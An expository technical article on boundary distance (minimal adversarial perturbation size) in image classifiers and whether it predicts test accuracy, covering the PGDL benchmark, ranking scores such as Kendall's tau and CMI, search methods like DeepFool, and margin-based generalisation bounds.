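# Distance to the decision boundary as a predictor of test accuracy in deep networks

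## What is the distance to the decision boundary, and what is it said to predict?

An image classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as cat, ship or truck. Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which compute the label through layers of simple arithmetic. A training algorithm adjusts the numbers used in that arithmetic, called weights, until the network labels a set of training images correctly. Almost any image that the network labels correctly can be changed slightly, often too slightly to see, so that the network returns a different label. The size of the smallest such change is the image's distance to the network's decision boundary. Since 2018, several researchers have proposed that these distances, usually averaged over the training images, indicate how accurate the network will be on images outside its training set.

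Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers, and much of it from images no more than 32 pixels wide. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of research on such small changes, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) expected most of the geometry to carry over to text or tabular data, but only where the length of a change is meaningful. Length is harder to define for text, because a word has no obvious equivalent to making a pixel one per cent brighter.

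### Scores, boundary and distance

For each input $x$, a classifier with $C$ classes computes one score per class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$, and predicts the class with the highest score. Many papers call these scores "logits". The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel, and the boundary is a surface in that space.

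Take an input $x$ that the network assigns to class $i$. Its boundary distance is

$$d(x) = \min_{\delta,\; j \neq i} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_i(x+\delta) = f_j(x+\delta).$$

The formula measures the shortest change $\delta$ that makes the score of some other class $j$ equal to the score of class $i$. This change is called the minimal adversarial perturbation. It ends on the boundary, and the slightest step beyond flips the label. The formula follows Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), whose *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* defined the distance as the smallest displacement that produces a score tie. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, by Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), still defines the boundary by a tie between two scores.

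The subscript $p$ indicates the norm, the rule for measuring length. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line length, the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the sizes of the individual changes, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the size of the largest one. Work on predicting accuracy mostly uses $\ell_2$.

"Adversarial" here means worst-case. According to Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, random noise has to be very strong to change a typical network's prediction, but a tiny change in the right direction is enough. The boundary distance is the distance to the closest point on the boundary, so it can be very small even when the boundary is far away in most directions.

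### A linear example

Suppose an input has two coordinates, $x = (x_1, x_2)$, and there are two classes. Class A has the score $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$, with weights $(3, 4)$ and bias $-5$. Class B always has the score 0. The boundary is then the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 5$.

At the input $(3, 4)$ the score of class A is $9 + 16 - 5 = 20$, so the classifier predicts A. The score has to fall by 20 to reach the boundary. It falls fastest in the direction opposite to the weights, by 5 for every unit of length, because the weights have length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. The boundary distance is therefore $20/5 = 4$. The closest boundary point is $(0.6, 0.8)$, where the score is $1.8 + 3.2 - 5 = 0$.

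The distance depends on the norm, so a reported distance means little unless the norm is given. Under $\ell_\infty$, both coordinates can move at once by the same amount, and moving each by $20/7 \approx 2.9$ is enough to reach the boundary. Under $\ell_1$, the smallest change that works is to move only the second coordinate, by 5.

Doubling the weights and the bias, to $(6, 8)$ and $-10$, also doubles the score at $(3, 4)$, to $18 + 32 - 10 = 40$. Every input keeps its label, and the distance is still $40/10 = 4$ because the boundary is the same line.

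Boundary distance differs from the output margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Doubling every score, for example, raises an output margin of 20 to 40 but leaves the classifier's predictions and the boundary distance unchanged. The output margin is also negative when the classifier is wrong, while boundary distance is a length and so is never negative, although some papers attach a minus sign to the distances of misclassified samples. The literature uses "margin" for either quantity, so readers have to check the formula to see which one a paper uses, as Mouton (2024) complains in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*.

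Something like the doubling can happen in practice. *Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) suggests that once a network fits all its training data, further training can keep inflating the scores while test error hardly changes. The network's output margins could then keep growing without it becoming any more accurate.

In the linear example, a single division gives the exact distance from the output margin. In a deep network, the same division gives only an estimate, because the steepness of the scores varies and the boundary bends. Paiton and colleagues call the exact solution infeasible for deep networks, so researchers use approximations. Some search for a short change to the sample that reaches the boundary, though it may be longer than the shortest possible one. Others, including Jiang and colleagues in 2018, use the single division and treat the network as linear around the sample.

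### Distances inside the network

Each layer of a network turns its input into a new list of numbers, called the representation at that layer, and passes it on. The hidden margin at a layer is how far that representation would have to move before the remaining layers produced a tie between classes.

Rescaling a network's layers can change its hidden margins without changing its predictions or its boundary distances in the input space. If a layer that copies its input comes before the linear classifier above, the hidden margin at that layer is 4, the same as the boundary distance. If the layer instead multiplies its input by 10, and the weights that follow are divided by 10, to $(0.3, 0.4)$, the representation of $(3, 4)$ becomes $(30, 40)$. The score is still $9 + 16 - 5 = 20$ and every prediction stays the same, but the weights now have length 0.5, so the hidden margin is $20/0.5 = 40$.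 Jiang and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that the same rescaling is possible in deep networks with the common ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers on and sets negative ones to zero. They therefore divided every hidden margin by a measure of how widely the representations at that layer spread. In the example, the spread also grows tenfold, so the division cancels the increase.

### Test accuracy and the generalisation gap

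Test accuracy is the share of samples a network labels correctly when those samples come from the same kind of source as the training data but were not used in training. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy. The two measures are nearly interchangeable for comparing networks with about the same training accuracy.

If network A has 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy, and network B has 100% and 85%, the gaps between training and test accuracy are 10 and 15 points. A has both the smaller gap and the higher test accuracy. A third network, C, with 70% training accuracy and 68% test accuracy, has the smallest gap, at 2 points, even though it has the lowest test accuracy.

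The 2018 study by Jiang and colleagues includes networks like C, because it obtained some of its small gaps by restraining networks so heavily that training accuracy fell. Later work mostly uses a benchmark that avoids this, Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL), which Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) describe in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*. PGDL is a contest built on about 550 trained image classifiers in eight tasks. According to Mouton, every one of them has a training accuracy of at least 99%. Their training accuracies therefore differ by at most one point, so if the test accuracies of two networks differ by more than that, the network with the higher test accuracy must also have the smaller gap. Mouton treats ranking by test accuracy and ranking by gap as equivalent. This is safe for the task based on photographs of house numbers, where test accuracy ranges from 70% to 95%.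 It is a little less safe for the task based on small pictures of clothing, where the best and worst networks are only 3.2 points apart and networks with similar test accuracy could swap places.

### The claim

Support vector machines, an older family of classifiers, place a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest training samples, and the size of that margin controls how well they generalise. In their review, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues make the strong claim that the distribution of $\ell_2$ boundary distances also controls how well neural networks generalise. They equate this with saying that the geometry around the training samples "determines" how well the network generalises.

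If every new image lay closer to some training image of its own class than that training image lies to the boundary, the network could not mislabel any of the new images. Real images do not come close to meeting this condition, because two photographs of different dogs differ by far more than the invisible change that can push one of them across the boundary. Whatever connects distance to accuracy in deep networks must therefore be less direct than this guarantee.

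"Determines" also overstates the evidence in the review, which relies mainly on the 2018 study by Jiang and colleagues. That study fitted a linear regression, and its best version used quartiles of the distances, but the review describes it as fitting a logistic model to their first moments. More importantly, the study combined distances from the input and three hidden layers, so a good fit is weak evidence about boundary distance by itself. Mouton and Theunissen (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, later found that distances in the input space do not generally predict generalisation unless the search for the boundary is confined to suitable directions.

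In a sense, the decision boundary trivially determines accuracy, because once we know where every region lies, we know every label the network will ever give. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) start from this observation in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, but they measure how much boundary there is rather than how far away it lies. In their experiments, convolutional networks (the usual design for images) were more accurate when they had less boundary, and the pattern was less stable for fully connected networks. The claim about distances is much more specific, namely that one number per training sample, or even the average of those numbers, captures enough of the boundary to be useful.

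### Why predict accuracy without a test set?

Testing a network on held-out examples is the best way to measure its accuracy when labelled data are plentiful, but sometimes they are scarce. One PGDL task uses 2,040 training photographs of flowers in 102 classes, or 20 per class, and holding out a fifth for testing would leave 16 per class for training. A small test set also gives an imprecise estimate. With 200 test images and a true accuracy of 90%, chance alone typically shifts the measured accuracy by about two percentage points in either direction.

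The PGDL organisers also had in mind automated architecture search, where a program tries many network designs and would otherwise need scarce validation data to choose among them. A measure that really tracks generalisation might also be useful as a training objective. Mouton adds a scientific motive, which is that a reliable predictor would be a clue to why deep networks generalise at all. For that purpose, it matters a great deal whether the predictor works for the right reason, even when test data are available.

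### Three versions of the claim

People who say that boundary distance predicts accuracy may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The claim that distance to the decision boundary predicts test accuracy may mean that distance *ranks networks*. Of two networks trained on the same data, the one whose training samples have the larger mean distance to the boundary is predicted to have the higher test accuracy. This is the PGDL task, which requires only the correct order within each pair of networks.

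The claim may be that distances *predict the gap as a number*, which was the aim of Jiang and colleagues in 2018. They summarised the distances at each of four layers by five statistics (the median, the two quartiles and two markers for the tails), took logarithms, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the gap from the resulting 20 numbers. Subtracting the predicted gap from the known training accuracy gives a predicted test accuracy. Fitting the formula requires a pool of networks whose gaps have already been measured with test data. The formula can then be applied to a new network without test data, provided that network resembles those in the pool.

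The claim may instead be that distance shows whether *a single sample* is at risk of being misclassified. *RAT* (2025) uses boundary distance, which it calls "robust radius", to measure confidence in individual predictions. It reports that misclassified inputs have smaller radii than correctly classified ones across several architectures and datasets. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) uses a relative version. It compares the change needed to flip an image's predicted label with the change typically needed for predictions of similar confidence, and treats an unusually small value as a sign of a possible error.

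"At risk" can also mean that a small perturbation would flip the label, whether or not the label is right. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) covers this kind of risk. It finds that the output margin, which is easy to compute, can replace the boundary distance, which is hard to compute, when both put the samples in the same order. The paper calls this property margin consistency.

The single-sample version could hold in every network while the ranking version fails. Suppose that in every network in a pool, the misclassified images lie half as far from the boundary as the correctly classified ones. Distance is then informative within each network, but one network may have distances twice as large as another's throughout and make just as many mistakes. Comparing samples within one network therefore does not show whether average distances are comparable between networks, and most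 of the literature on generalisation is about comparisons between networks.

### How researchers score the predictions

For rankings the simplest score is Kendall's rank correlation, written $\tau$. Go through all pairs of networks and check whether the predictor and the true test accuracy put the pair in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

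Suppose three networks have mean distances of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 and test accuracies of 80%, 88% and 85%. The first network has the smallest distance and the lowest accuracy, so both pairs that include it agree. The third has a larger distance than the second but a lower accuracy, so that pair disagrees, and $\tau = (2-1)/3 = 1/3$. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give $-1$, and a predictor unrelated to accuracy gives about 0.

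A measure can reach a respectable $\tau$ by tracking only one training setting that affects generalisation. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 networks while varying seven settings, including depth (the number of layers), batch size and learning rate. They considered a hypothetical measure that captures depth perfectly but ranks networks of equal depth at random. It would reach $\tau = 0.362$ on their networks because depth affects generalisation. When they compared only networks that differ in a single setting, and averaged over the settings, its score fell to 0.11.

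Conditional mutual information (CMI), the official PGDL score, is meant to distinguish between two ways a change in a setting could affect both the measure and generalisation. The change may alter the measure, and the altered measure may reflect whatever improves generalisation. Or the change may affect the measure and generalisation separately, in which case the measure adds no information beyond the setting itself.

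1. Pick a pair of training settings, for instance depth and learning rate, and sort the networks into groups that share the same values of both.
2. Within each group, go through the pairs of networks and record two signs: whether the measure rises or falls from one network to the other, and whether the generalisation gap does.
3. Compute the mutual information between the two signs, that is, how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and average it over the groups.
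4. Divide by the total uncertainty about the sign of the gap, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat for every pair of settings, keep the *lowest* result, and multiply by 100.

The score is strict because it takes the minimum over the groupings. The measure that only reflects depth scores close to 0, because some groupings hold depth fixed, and within those it predicts no better than chance.

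CMI values look low to anyone used to percentages. If a measure orders three quarters of the pairs correctly in every group, $\tau$ is 0.5 but CMI is only about 19. If it orders nine in ten correctly, CMI is about 53. CMI also doesn't show the direction of the relationship. A measure that orders three quarters of the pairs incorrectly also scores about 19, because reversing its predictions would make three quarters of them correct. This is one reason to report Kendall's correlation alongside CMI, as Mouton does.

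Numerical predictions need another yardstick, the coefficient of determination:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (\hat g_k - g_k)^2}{\sum_k (g_k - \bar g)^2},$$

where $g_k$ is the true gap of network $k$, $\hat g_k$ the predicted gap and $\bar g$ the average true gap. Perfect predictions give 1. Predicting the average every time gives 0, and doing worse than that gives a negative number. If the true gaps are 10, 20 and 30 points and the predictions are 12, 20 and 28, then $R^2 = 1 - 8/200 = 0.96$. Predictions of 40, 50 and 60 have the order exactly right, with $\tau = 1$, and an $R^2$ of $-12.5$.

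A formula with 20 adjustable coefficients can fit chance patterns in the networks it was tuned on, so Jiang and colleagues in 2018 also fitted theirs on nine tenths of the networks, computed $R^2$ on the remaining tenth, and averaged the results over ten such splits. The held-out networks still had the same design and dataset as the others, which makes this an easier test than a new architecture or a new kind of image.

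All of these scores except CMI are averages over many comparisons, so they can hide settings in which a measure consistently fails. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures derived from the 2019 collection and found that each one *always* predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting. This is a reason to be cautious about average scores, but it doesn't show whether boundary distance fails in the same way, because that collection measured margins only at the output.

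Zhang and Louis similarly found that a tenfold change in learning rate barely affected their network's test error but reversed the trend of a popular measure computed from the weights. They want anyone who proposes a new measure to check it for this kind of fragility. Rescaling the weights does not change boundary distance, as the linear example showed, but the choice of training method can. On 100 correctly classified test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Paiton and colleagues found that the way a network was trained affected its boundary distances much more than its architecture or test accuracy did.

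## How is the smallest perturbation found?

In a linear classifier, one division gives the exact distance to the boundary. Most deep networks are only piecewise linear. Each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input, and as long as no unit switches, the scores change linearly and the division remains exact. But many units may switch between the input and the closest boundary point, and a layer of only 100 units has up to $2^{100}$ combinations of on and off.

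Finding the distance to the decision boundary is at least as hard as deciding whether any change of at most a given length can flip the label, because knowing the distance answers that question. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that this second problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

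### The first-order estimate

Suppose a network assigns the input $x$ to class $i$, and let $g(x) = f_i(x) - f_j(x)$ be the lead of class $i$ over some other class $j$. On the boundary between the two classes this lead is zero. For a small change $\delta$,

$$g(x+\delta) \approx g(x) + \nabla g(x) \cdot \delta,$$

where the gradient $\nabla g(x)$ lists how fast the lead grows as each input value increases. The estimate treats this approximation as exact all the way to the boundary. To bring the lead down to zero, the change must satisfy $\nabla g(x) \cdot \delta = -g(x)$. The shortest such change in the $\ell_2$ norm points directly against the gradient, and its length is

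$$\hat d_j(x) = \frac{f_i(x) - f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_j(x)\|_2}.$$

The first-order estimate of the boundary distance is the smallest of these values over all other classes $j$. For $\ell_\infty$, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and for $\ell_1$ it becomes the largest absolute entry. In the earlier linear example, these rules give the exact distance in all three norms.

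The estimate can be wrong when the boundary is curved. Suppose class A has the score $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and class B has the constant score 1. The boundary is then the circle $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$, with A outside and B inside. At $(2, 0)$, A leads by $4 - 1 = 3$ and the gradient has length 4, so the estimate is $3/4 = 0.75$, but the true distance is 1. At $(0.5, 0)$, B leads by $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ and the gradient has length 1, so the estimate is again 0.75, but the true distance is 0.5.

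The error depends on how the slope changes between the point and the circle. From outside, the slope falls from 4 to 2, so the lead shrinks more slowly than the estimate assumes and the estimate is too small. From inside, the slope rises from 1 to 2 and the estimate is too large. This overestimate grows without limit as the starting point nears the centre. At $(0.1, 0)$ the estimate is $0.99/0.2 = 4.95$ for a true distance of 0.9, and at the centre the gradient is zero, so the formula would divide by zero.

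### DeepFool

An obvious remedy is to take the step that the estimate suggests and then estimate again from the new point. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned this into an algorithm:

1. At the current point, compute the lead over every other class and the gradient of that lead.
2. Divide each lead by the length of its gradient, and pick the class with the smallest result.
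3. Move by that distance against the gradient.
4. If the label is still the original one, repeat from the new point.
5. Otherwise stop, add up all the steps, and lengthen the total by 2% to make sure that it crosses the boundary.

With two classes, this is a version of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. In the circle example, starting at $(2, 0)$, the first coordinate goes to 1.25, then 1.025, then about 1.0003. The steps add up to 0.9997, close to the true distance of 1. They approach the circle without crossing it, so the extra 2% helps push the point across.

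The result is worse from $(0.5, 0)$. The first step has length 0.75 and lands outside the circle, at $(1.25, 0)$. The label has changed, so DeepFool stops and returns a distance of at least 0.75, which is 50% more than the true distance of 0.5.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is greedy and may miss the shortest perturbation, but the perturbations it found were slightly shorter than those of an older optimisation method. It usually needed fewer than three steps, and on a small CIFAR-10 network it took 0.22 seconds per image, against more than 7 seconds for the older method. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of equal size in every pixel, produced perturbations that were typically about five times as long in the $\ell_2$ norm as those of their algorithm.

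Their measurements also give an early reason to doubt that distance predicts accuracy. They tested two networks on each of three datasets. The more accurate network had the larger average distance on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but the smaller one on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Three pairs of networks with different designs cannot settle the question, but they show that a more accurate network need not have a larger average distance to its boundary.

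### Smaller steps and steps back

Mouton modified DeepFool to measure distances more exactly. His version multiplies every step by a factor such as 0.25, keeps pixel values within their valid range, and can step back after crossing the boundary. It stops when the distance no longer changes, not when the label first changes. Stepping back fixes the failure inside the circle. After landing at 1.25, the search returns to 1.025 and then 1.0003, giving a distance of about 0.5.

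The search may also reach the boundary at a point other than the closest one, and smaller steps can reduce this error. For example, if the two scores are $x_1^2 + 4x_2^2$ and 4, the boundary is the ellipse $x_1^2 + 4x_2^2 = 4$. The closest boundary point to $(2, 2)$ is 1.419 away, but full DeepFool steps from there lead to one 1.446 away. With steps a quarter as long, the search recalculates its direction more often and ends 1.433 away, which removes about half of the excess distance.

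Mouton compared his modified DeepFool with a constrained optimiser, a general-purpose program that minimises the distance while requiring a tie between class scores and valid pixel values. He had earlier chosen the optimiser as the most precise method available, and running it on a set of small networks had taken 240 processor cores. The comparison used ten CIFAR-10 networks from PGDL and 500 training images per network. With any step factor below 1, the modified DeepFool found shorter average distances than the optimiser did. The smallest factor, 0.25, gave the shortest distances but took more steps.

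He then used the most exact setting to test the first-order estimate. The two methods agreed on samples close to the boundary, but the estimate was unreliable for distant samples. The average estimate was too high for all ten CIFAR-10 networks, but only slightly too high or too low for ten networks from another PGDL task. Earlier work on fully connected networks had found severe underestimates for distant samples, so there is no standard correction.

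This finding is more certain for the overestimates than for the underestimates. The true distance cannot exceed the length of a perturbation that reaches the boundary, so an estimate above that length must be too high. An estimate below it might still be right, if the search has missed a closer point. In Mouton's tests, measuring the distance more exactly hardly improved the ranking of networks by accuracy.

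### Other ways to search

Penalised optimisation replaces the requirement to reach the boundary with a cost for falling short of it. The version that Carlini and Wagner made popular can be written as

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2 + c \cdot \max\Big(0,\; f_i(x+\delta) - \max_{j \neq i} f_j(x+\delta)\Big).$$

The second term is positive while class $i$ leads and zero otherwise. The result depends on the weight $c$. In the circle example, starting from $(2, 0)$, the best solution for $c = 0.2$ is not to move, because moving would increase the first term more than it reduces the second. For $c = 0.4$ the best solution is to move to $(1.25, 0)$, and it reaches the circle only when $c$ is at least 0.5. The method therefore has to repeat the whole optimisation for many values of $c$, which makes it slow.

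Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) avoids the search for a weight. It looks for a label change at a fixed distance from the image, shrinks that distance if it succeeds, enlarges it if it fails, and tries again. The fast adaptive boundary attack, like DeepFool, treats the boundary as locally flat, but it takes the limits on pixel values into account when it computes each step, pulls the search back towards the original image, and restarts from random points. According to Mouton, it finds shorter perturbations than DeepFool but needs more computation. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) combines ideas from DDN and the fast adaptive boundary attack in a method that, unlike DDN, also works for norms other than $\ell_2$.

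*AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of attack methods, separates minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, from fixed-budget attacks, which try to make the network as wrong as possible within a given distance. Many well-known attacks are fixed-budget. They show only whether the label can change within that distance, so they can miss differences in boundary distance between networks. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) reports two CIFAR-10 networks with 0% and 1.4% accuracy under attack at the same $\ell_\infty$ budget, although the second network's mean boundary distance was about twice the first's.

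A fixed-budget attack can still give a rough distance. Burfitt and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method this way, accepting a looser upper bound on the distance in exchange for speed.

### How close do the searches come?

Every perturbation that changes the label gives an upper bound on the boundary distance. This makes searches easy to compare, since the shortest result is always closest to the true distance. Brau and colleagues ran three searches on the same test images and used the shortest result for each image as the reference.

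| Method | Network evaluations per image | Mean $\ell_2$ distance, MNIST | Mean $\ell_2$ distance, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 2 to 3 per class | 1.526 | 0.346 |
| DDN | 1,000 | 1.287 | 0.338 |
| Penalised optimisation | about 30,000 (MNIST) or 51,000 (CIFAR-10) | 1.198 | 0.289 |
| Shortest of the three | all of the above | 1.172 | 0.283 |

DeepFool's average perturbation was 30% longer than the shortest found on MNIST and 22% longer on CIFAR-10. Penalised optimisation came within about 2% of the shortest on both datasets but needed over a thousand times as many evaluations as DeepFool. The comparison covers only correctly classified images fairly close to the boundary.

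DeepFool's overestimate varied between the networks in this study, which used one network per dataset. If it varies as much between networks trained on the same data, it could reverse the ranking of two networks whose true average distances differ by only a few per cent. An error of 25% would not affect the ranking if it were the same for every network.

Newer searches find shorter perturbations. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested seven minimum-norm attacks on 30 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks designed to resist perturbations. They recorded the shortest perturbation that any attack found for each image, then scored combinations of attacks by how closely they matched this record over the whole range of distances. No single attack was sufficient, and the best combinations for $\ell_2$ relied on primal-dual gradient descent, an augmented Lagrangian method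 called ALMA, and a minimum-norm version of projected gradient descent. DDN was also a candidate but received none of the $\ell_2$ budget.

With 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, the combinations scored between 98% and just under 100% on 13 networks that were not used to choose them. A score of 100% means only that a combination equals the best result of those seven attacks, which did not include DeepFool, so a shorter perturbation could still exist that all seven missed. In work on generalisation, testing 5,000 training images for each of PGDL's 550 or so networks this way would require 33 billion passes, so estimates that need less computation will probably remain the usual choice there.

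### Bounds from below

To know how far an upper bound is from the truth, we need a lower bound, a distance within which *no* change can flip the label. Verification methods prove such bounds. Complete methods solve the NP-complete question directly and so fail on large networks. Others calculate conservative limits on what each layer can output, which is faster but can make the lower bound far too small. Randomised smoothing instead certifies a new classifier that averages the original network's decisions over many noisy copies of the input, so the certificate does not apply to the original network.

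CLEVER, a popular alternative, estimates a lower bound without proving it. It samples gradients around an image, uses them to estimate the steepest slope nearby, and divides the lead by this slope. In the circle example, the steepest slope within 0.5 of $(0.5, 0)$ is 2, so the lower bound would be $0.75/2 = 0.375$, below the true distance of 0.5. In thousands of dimensions, however, the samples can miss the steepest places, which makes the estimated bound too high.

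In tests by Siedel and colleagues, CLEVER often gave a wrong value, one larger than the length of a perturbation they had already found. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and the $\ell_2$ norm, this happened for about 15% of 500 images, and running CLEVER on them took more than 18 hours. For a network trained with random noise and other image changes, 54% of the $\ell_\infty$ values were wrong in this way.

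Brau and colleagues obtain a lower bound from a much simpler search. They compute the gradient once per class and follow a straight line against it until they reach the boundary, at length $t$. They prove that for samples close enough to a smooth boundary, the true distance lies between $t/\rho$ and $t$, where $\rho$ is a constant between $\sqrt{2}$ and 2. This supports Mouton's finding that gradients are reliable near the boundary. Nobody can calculate how close a sample must be for a realistic network, so Brau and colleagues estimated it from data, and a few images on two of their four datasets violated the resulting bound.

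### Choices that change the number

The measured distance depends on the norm and on several conventions, so even a perfect search would not give a unique value. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Siedel and colleagues, the mean distance was 3.66 in $\ell_1$, 0.146 in $\ell_2$ and 0.0052 in $\ell_\infty$. The last figure means changing every pixel value by about 1.3 of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file. Their network trained with noise had distances about twice as large in all three norms, so the choice of norm did not affect the ranking of these two networks. It can affect the ranking when networks resist small changes to many pixels but not large changes to a few.

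The measured distance also depends on how the inputs are scaled. Many researchers subtract the average from each pixel value and divide by the standard deviation before training. If the standard deviation is 0.25, this makes every distance four times as long. Mouton found distances roughly ten times smaller in two PGDL tasks that keep pixel values between 0 and 1 than in the tasks that standardise them. Networks within a task share the same scaling, so their rankings are unaffected, but raw distances from different tasks are not comparable. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead report each distance as a fraction of the length of the image vector.

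Restricting the search to valid pixel values can lengthen the distance but never shorten it, because it only rules out perturbations, such as making a white pixel brighter. Mouton applies this restriction, but the original DeepFool and Brau and colleagues do not. Results also depend on the software. Siedel and colleagues found that the DeepFool implementation in a widely used toolbox often returned much longer perturbations than a simple search with small steps, so knowing which algorithm a study used is not enough to tell how accurate its distances are.

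Finally, studies differ in how they treat misclassified samples. The original DeepFool measures how far these samples are from losing their wrong label, Mouton leaves them out, and Siedel and colleagues count their distance as zero. The choice makes little difference on PGDL's training images, because every network labels at least 99% of them correctly. On test images, counting errors as zero makes the mean distance depend directly on test accuracy. If the correctly classified images have a mean distance of 1.0 in two networks with test accuracies of 90% and 80%, the overall means become 0.9 and 0.8, and distance appears to predict accuracy perfectly.

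## Does theory link the distance to test error?

If a network labels a training image correctly, it also correctly labels any new image of the same class that is closer to the training image than the decision boundary is. Some theorists have used this to derive upper limits on test error. Others have started from an error rate and derived a limit on the distance. Nearly all the results are inequalities, which can hold for every network in a pool without putting any two of them in the right order.

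### Counting cells

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, consider a network that labels every training sample correctly, with every boundary distance greater than some length $\gamma$. Their argument has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that no two points in a cell are more than $\gamma$ apart.
2. Split each cell by class. The total number of cells, $K$, is then the number of regions times the number of classes.
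3. If a cell contains a training sample, the network must label everything else in that cell correctly too.
4. Errors can therefore occur only in cells without a training sample. When there are many more samples than cells, such cells are unlikely to hold much of the probability.

With $n$ training samples, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$|\text{test error} - \text{training error}| \le \sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

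The theorem assumes that all samples come independently from the same source. It assumes nothing about the network's architecture or training.

In practice, $K$ is too large for the bound to be useful. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the main term, $\sqrt{2K\ln 2/n}$, is below 1 only if $K$ is under about 36,000. With more cells, the bound is uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 1. To bring the term down to 0.1, $K$ would have to be about 360. But cutting a 3,072-dimensional cube in half along each dimension already gives $2^{3072}$ cells, a number with 925 digits. Even these cells are far too big. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each cell has a diagonal of about 28, while the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Siedel and colleagues had a mean boundary distance of 0.146.

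Real images fill only a small part of the cube, and Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, use this to reduce the count. They assume that the data lie on a smooth $k$-dimensional surface, which about $(C/\rho)^k$ balls of radius $\rho$ can cover. The constant $C$ depends on the surface. With $N$ classes, the main term becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 2 \cdot N\,(2C/\gamma)^k}{n}}.$$

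On a ten-dimensional surface, doubling the distance $\gamma$ makes the term 32 times smaller, while doubling the number of samples makes it only 1.4 times smaller. But with ten classes, ten dimensions and 50,000 samples, the bound drops below 1 only when $\gamma$ is at least $0.88\,C$. By the same formula, a single ball of radius $C$ covers the whole surface, so every training image would have to be almost as far from the boundary as the dataset is wide.

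The theorem also uses the smallest boundary distance in the training set, whereas most studies of accuracy use the mean. A version by Xu and Mannor allows some samples to lie closer than $\gamma$ and adds their share to the bound. Suppose all distances are 1 in one network, while in another half are 0.2 and half are 1.8. The means are equal, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ the samples closer than $\gamma$ add 50 percentage points to the second network's bound and nothing to the first's. If this theory supports any summary of the distances, it is one that describes the samples nearest the boundary.

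Later work has reduced the dependence on $K$, which Xu and Mannor had named as a weakness. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) gives a bound that depends only on the training samples and was exponentially smaller in its simulations. But this improvement does not solve the problem that nearly all new photographs lie too far from every training photograph for the guarantee to apply.

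The implication also holds in only one direction. As *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) points out, a model can generalise well without coming from a robust learning algorithm. Xu and Mannor prove that a weaker kind of robustness is both necessary and sufficient for generalisation, but this weaker condition does not involve boundary distance. It only requires the average loss on nearly all possible test sets to stay close to the average training loss, which is nearly a restatement of generalisation.

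### From output margins to distances

A different family of bounds starts from the output margin, which is much easier to compute. The theorem of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, holds for every threshold $q > 0$ at once:

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \big(\text{share of training samples with output margin} \le q\big) \;+\; \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\|X\|_2\, R}{q\,n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

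The symbol $\tilde O$ omits constant and logarithmic factors, and $\|X\|_2$ measures the overall size of the training inputs. $R$ is the network's spectral complexity, whose main factor is the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the most its weights can stretch any vector. The theorem again assumes independent samples from one source, and it applies to any network built from weight matrices and fixed activations of limited steepness, such as ReLU.

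Doubling all the scores doubles $R$ along with every output margin, so the bound is unaffected. The product of spectral norms also links the theorem to boundary distance, because for ReLU networks it is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. To produce a tie between two classes, the list of scores has to move by at least the output margin divided by $\sqrt 2$. The input must then move by at least

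$$d(x) \ge \frac{\text{output margin}}{\sqrt 2\, L}.$$

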